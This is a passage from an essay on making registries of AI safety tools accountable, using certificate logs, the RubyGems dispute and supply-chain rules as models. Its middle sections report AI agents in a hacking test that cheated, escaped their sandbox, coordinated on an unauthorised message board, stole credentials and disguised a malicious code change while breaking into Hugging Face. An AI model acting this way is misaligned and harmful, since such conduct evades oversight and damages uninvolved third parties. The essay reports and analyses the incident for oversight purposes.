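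The logs need checking too. A log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash covers everything. If the operator removes or changes an old entry, that final hash changes, and anyone who saved the earlier one can prove it. Chrome also requires promises from logs run by at least two different operators, so a dishonest authority would need help from both to hide a certificate.

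An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the owner can now discover it within hours or days if someone is watching, as with the signing log for software. A registry of safety tools could publish a similar log of every listing, change and removal. SafeLab, the imaginary maker of the guard model guard-2, could then get an alert if someone else listed a model in its name or changed the link to guard-2.

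### RubyGems and who holds the keys

The dispute over RubyGems was about who had the right to control a registry. RubyGems is the package ecosystem for the programming language Ruby, and a nonprofit called Ruby Central pays for and runs its public site. In September 2025, Ruby Central took control of the project's code repositories and removed the access of several longtime maintainers, saying it had to secure the software supply chain. The maintainers called this a hostile takeover and argued that paying for the site didn't make Ruby Central the owner of the code.

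The maintainers noticed as soon as they lost access, and the public found out within about ten days, when one of them published an account of the events. Users could check that the packages hadn't changed, since many projects' lockfiles contain hashes, but they couldn't check who held the administrators' passwords. Ruby Central didn't fully know either. It later acknowledged that it hadn't changed the credentials of the site's main cloud account, which a former maintainer could still use at the end of September.

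In October, the team behind the Ruby language took over the code repositories, while Ruby Central continued to run the site. Some former maintainers set up a rival package server. This gave users some choice, but nobody had written down in advance who owned what or how to settle a disagreement. A registry can avoid much of this by publishing who can change it, which body can remove them, and for what reasons.

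### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and looking for ways to cheat. They escaped through Artifactory, a server that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages without giving them internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

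| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents scanning its network. Staff on call advise that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over Artifactory, and takes it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, without knowing who did it. |
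| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public. |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, but this took between two and four days, over a weekend. Anzenna, a security vendor, reports that the system detected the attack but didn't rate it as serious enough to wake anyone. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

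OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed the link by comparing evidence they had gathered separately. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored online, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own records. Such specific matches are hard to explain by chance, so they are much better evidence than mere agreement that something had gone wrong.

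Users could verify only part of Hugging Face's account. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and had verified that its own published software was clean. Users who had recorded a guard model's hash before July could download the model again and compare. Others would need the developer's signature, which most models lack. These checks mattered because one agent had found working credentials for 14 users' accounts, with permission to change files, and a change made with those credentials would have looked like the owner's own work. Users could not check what the agents had read, and Hugging Face advised them to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

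### An outside review, on the company's terms

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what its agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices for the evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the board's importance when they investigated the alerts in early July.

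The review was less independent than an audit of a company's accounts. OpenAI chose the dates and the questions, and could remove any non-public information from the report. Greenblatt's shorter account with the same title (2026) lists the subjects the agreement did not cover, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. The reviewers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers affected some decisions about the text.

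However, OpenAI gave the reviewers more than a thousand complete records of the agents' work and invited them back twice when they said the data was incomplete. The reviewers state that the report notes anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. An earlier review had stricter terms. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text.

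The reviewers' biggest problem was a lack of independent checkers. Three people couldn't read all the material, so they relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had carried out roughly 5% of the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had been too critical, because other agents had approved the change. The reviewers saw no sign that the model was lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

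A registry is easier to audit than an AI company, because most of the evidence is public. Anyone can check the links on ROOST's list or rerun an eval from the Register without asking permission. An auditor needs the curator's cooperation only for private matters such as appeals, rejected submissions and passwords. The curator should agree in advance to publish the auditor's findings unchanged, except for details that would help an attacker.

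### Logs, appeals, mirrors and rivals

A public change log is the easiest of the other remedies to provide. Registries that keep their lists on GitHub already have one. Each commit's hash depends on the commits before it, so anyone with an older copy can tell if a curator rewrites the history. The log needs to cover corrections as well as listings. Forlini noticed that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" its account of the break-in to clarify that the attack hadn't compromised another company, Modal. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists further corrections, including to the length of the attack. Corrections are a good sign, but readers of the first version need a dated note to know that something has changed.

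Curators should record a reason for each removal, because the reason affects how quickly users need to act. Users have months to replace a guard model removed because its maintainer has left, but only hours if it was removed because its file steals passwords. The registry can withhold details of an unfixed flaw and add them later.

An appeal is much more useful if someone new decides it. On the Inspect Evals Register, the human maintainers give authors a second opinion on Claude's blocks, but an author who disagrees with the maintainers cannot appeal further. Small registries could agree to hear each other's appeals, which would take little work if disputes are rare.

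A mirror is a copy of a registry that someone else keeps. It protects users if the original disappears, and differences between the two can reveal tampering. But a mirror can also introduce tampering. During the OpenAI tests, an agent tricked Artifactory into storing the agent's own software under the name of a trusted package. OpenAI found no evidence that anything had run that software. Users of a mirror can defeat this kind of substitution by comparing each file's hash with one from the original registry.

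Rival registries give users an alternative, which may be the only way to get a curator who ignores complaints to respond. They are less useful as a check on accuracy, because registries often copy each other. If five registries take their description of guard-2 from SafeLab's website, their agreement is not independent evidence that the description is accurate.

AI companies may report more problems if they can do so privately. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes a proposal to collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, warn those affected and publish general lessons. Such a system could help curators, but users couldn't use it to check the information a particular registry gave them.

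### Do existing rules reach a list of links?

Two sets of rules for open-source software come close to covering registries of safety tools, but neither fits a registry that only links to the tools. In February 2024, the Open Source Security Foundation and CISA published voluntary principles for package repositories that describe four levels of security, from 0 to 3. The lower levels include basics such as offering two-factor login and publishing a way to report flaws, while the higher ones include requiring two-factor login for all maintainers and supporting provenance.

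PyPI and npm can follow all of these principles. A registry that only lists links can't require two-factor login from tool developers, because they don't have accounts with it, but it can still apply the principles to its own curators. Someone who steals a curator's password could point the entry for garak at a malicious copy, and users would follow the link. The curators should therefore use strong logins, and the registry should publish an address for security reports.

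The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and creates a category called the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support for developing specific open-source products intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, in some cases, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. They can't be fined under the Act. Manufacturers have had to report such flaws since 11 September 2026, but most of the Act, including the article on stewards, applies only from 11 December 2027.

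A registry that only links to tools probably isn't a steward of them, since it doesn't support their development. Under the Act's preamble, merely hosting open-source software on a repository also doesn't count as putting it on the market. But an organisation can be a steward of some tools and only list others. ROOST may well be a steward of its own rules engine, Osprey, but not of the other makers' tools on its list. Someone who reads that ROOST follows the Act would need to know which tools that covers.

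Both sets of rules are mostly about keeping intruders out and dealing with flaws in code, so neither would make anyone check whether a guard model catches harmful content or whether a listing is accurate.

### Does more checking give the checkers too much power?

Every check gives someone the power to exclude others. Ruby Central gave security as its reason for removing maintainers. Browser makers had good grounds for putting DigiNotar out of business within weeks, but a handful of companies now decide which certificate authorities and logs are trusted. If most users relied on one registry of safety tools, its curators would have similar power over every small developer, and a company that wanted a critical eval removed could lobby them.

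Even light requirements can drive volunteers away. In 2022, PyPI told the maintainers of its most-downloaded packages that they would have to use two-factor login. The maintainer of one such package, atomicwrites, objected to the extra demand on an unpaid project and deleted the package to avoid it, which broke other people's software. Two-factor login takes a few minutes to set up, but an outside review of a guard model could take weeks, which would be harder for a student to manage than for Google.

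Part of the answer is to separate checking a tool from deciding whether people may use it. If a registry lists the tool and publishes its findings, users can decide for themselves, and the curator's mistakes do less harm than if the tool were unavailable. The registry can reserve blocking for malware and impostors, because waiting for users to read a warning about those would be dangerous. The registry should also do most of the review work itself. Dana shouldn't have to pay for a second AI review of dose-check or reply to every false alarm.

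This only partly meets the objection, because many companies would refuse to install anything marked "not reviewed", and a small project could wait a long time for its review. A registry could reduce the unfairness by choosing some tools to review at random instead of starting with the best known, and by showing how long each unreviewed tool has waited.

Certificate logs are the best evidence that more checking can also spread power. Before these logs, an authority could keep a false certificate secret from the site's owner. Now the owner can find it without permission from the authority, the browser maker or the log's operator. The kind of check matters more than the amount. A curator has less power over a user who can repeat a check on her own computer and publish a different result than over one who has only the curator's word.
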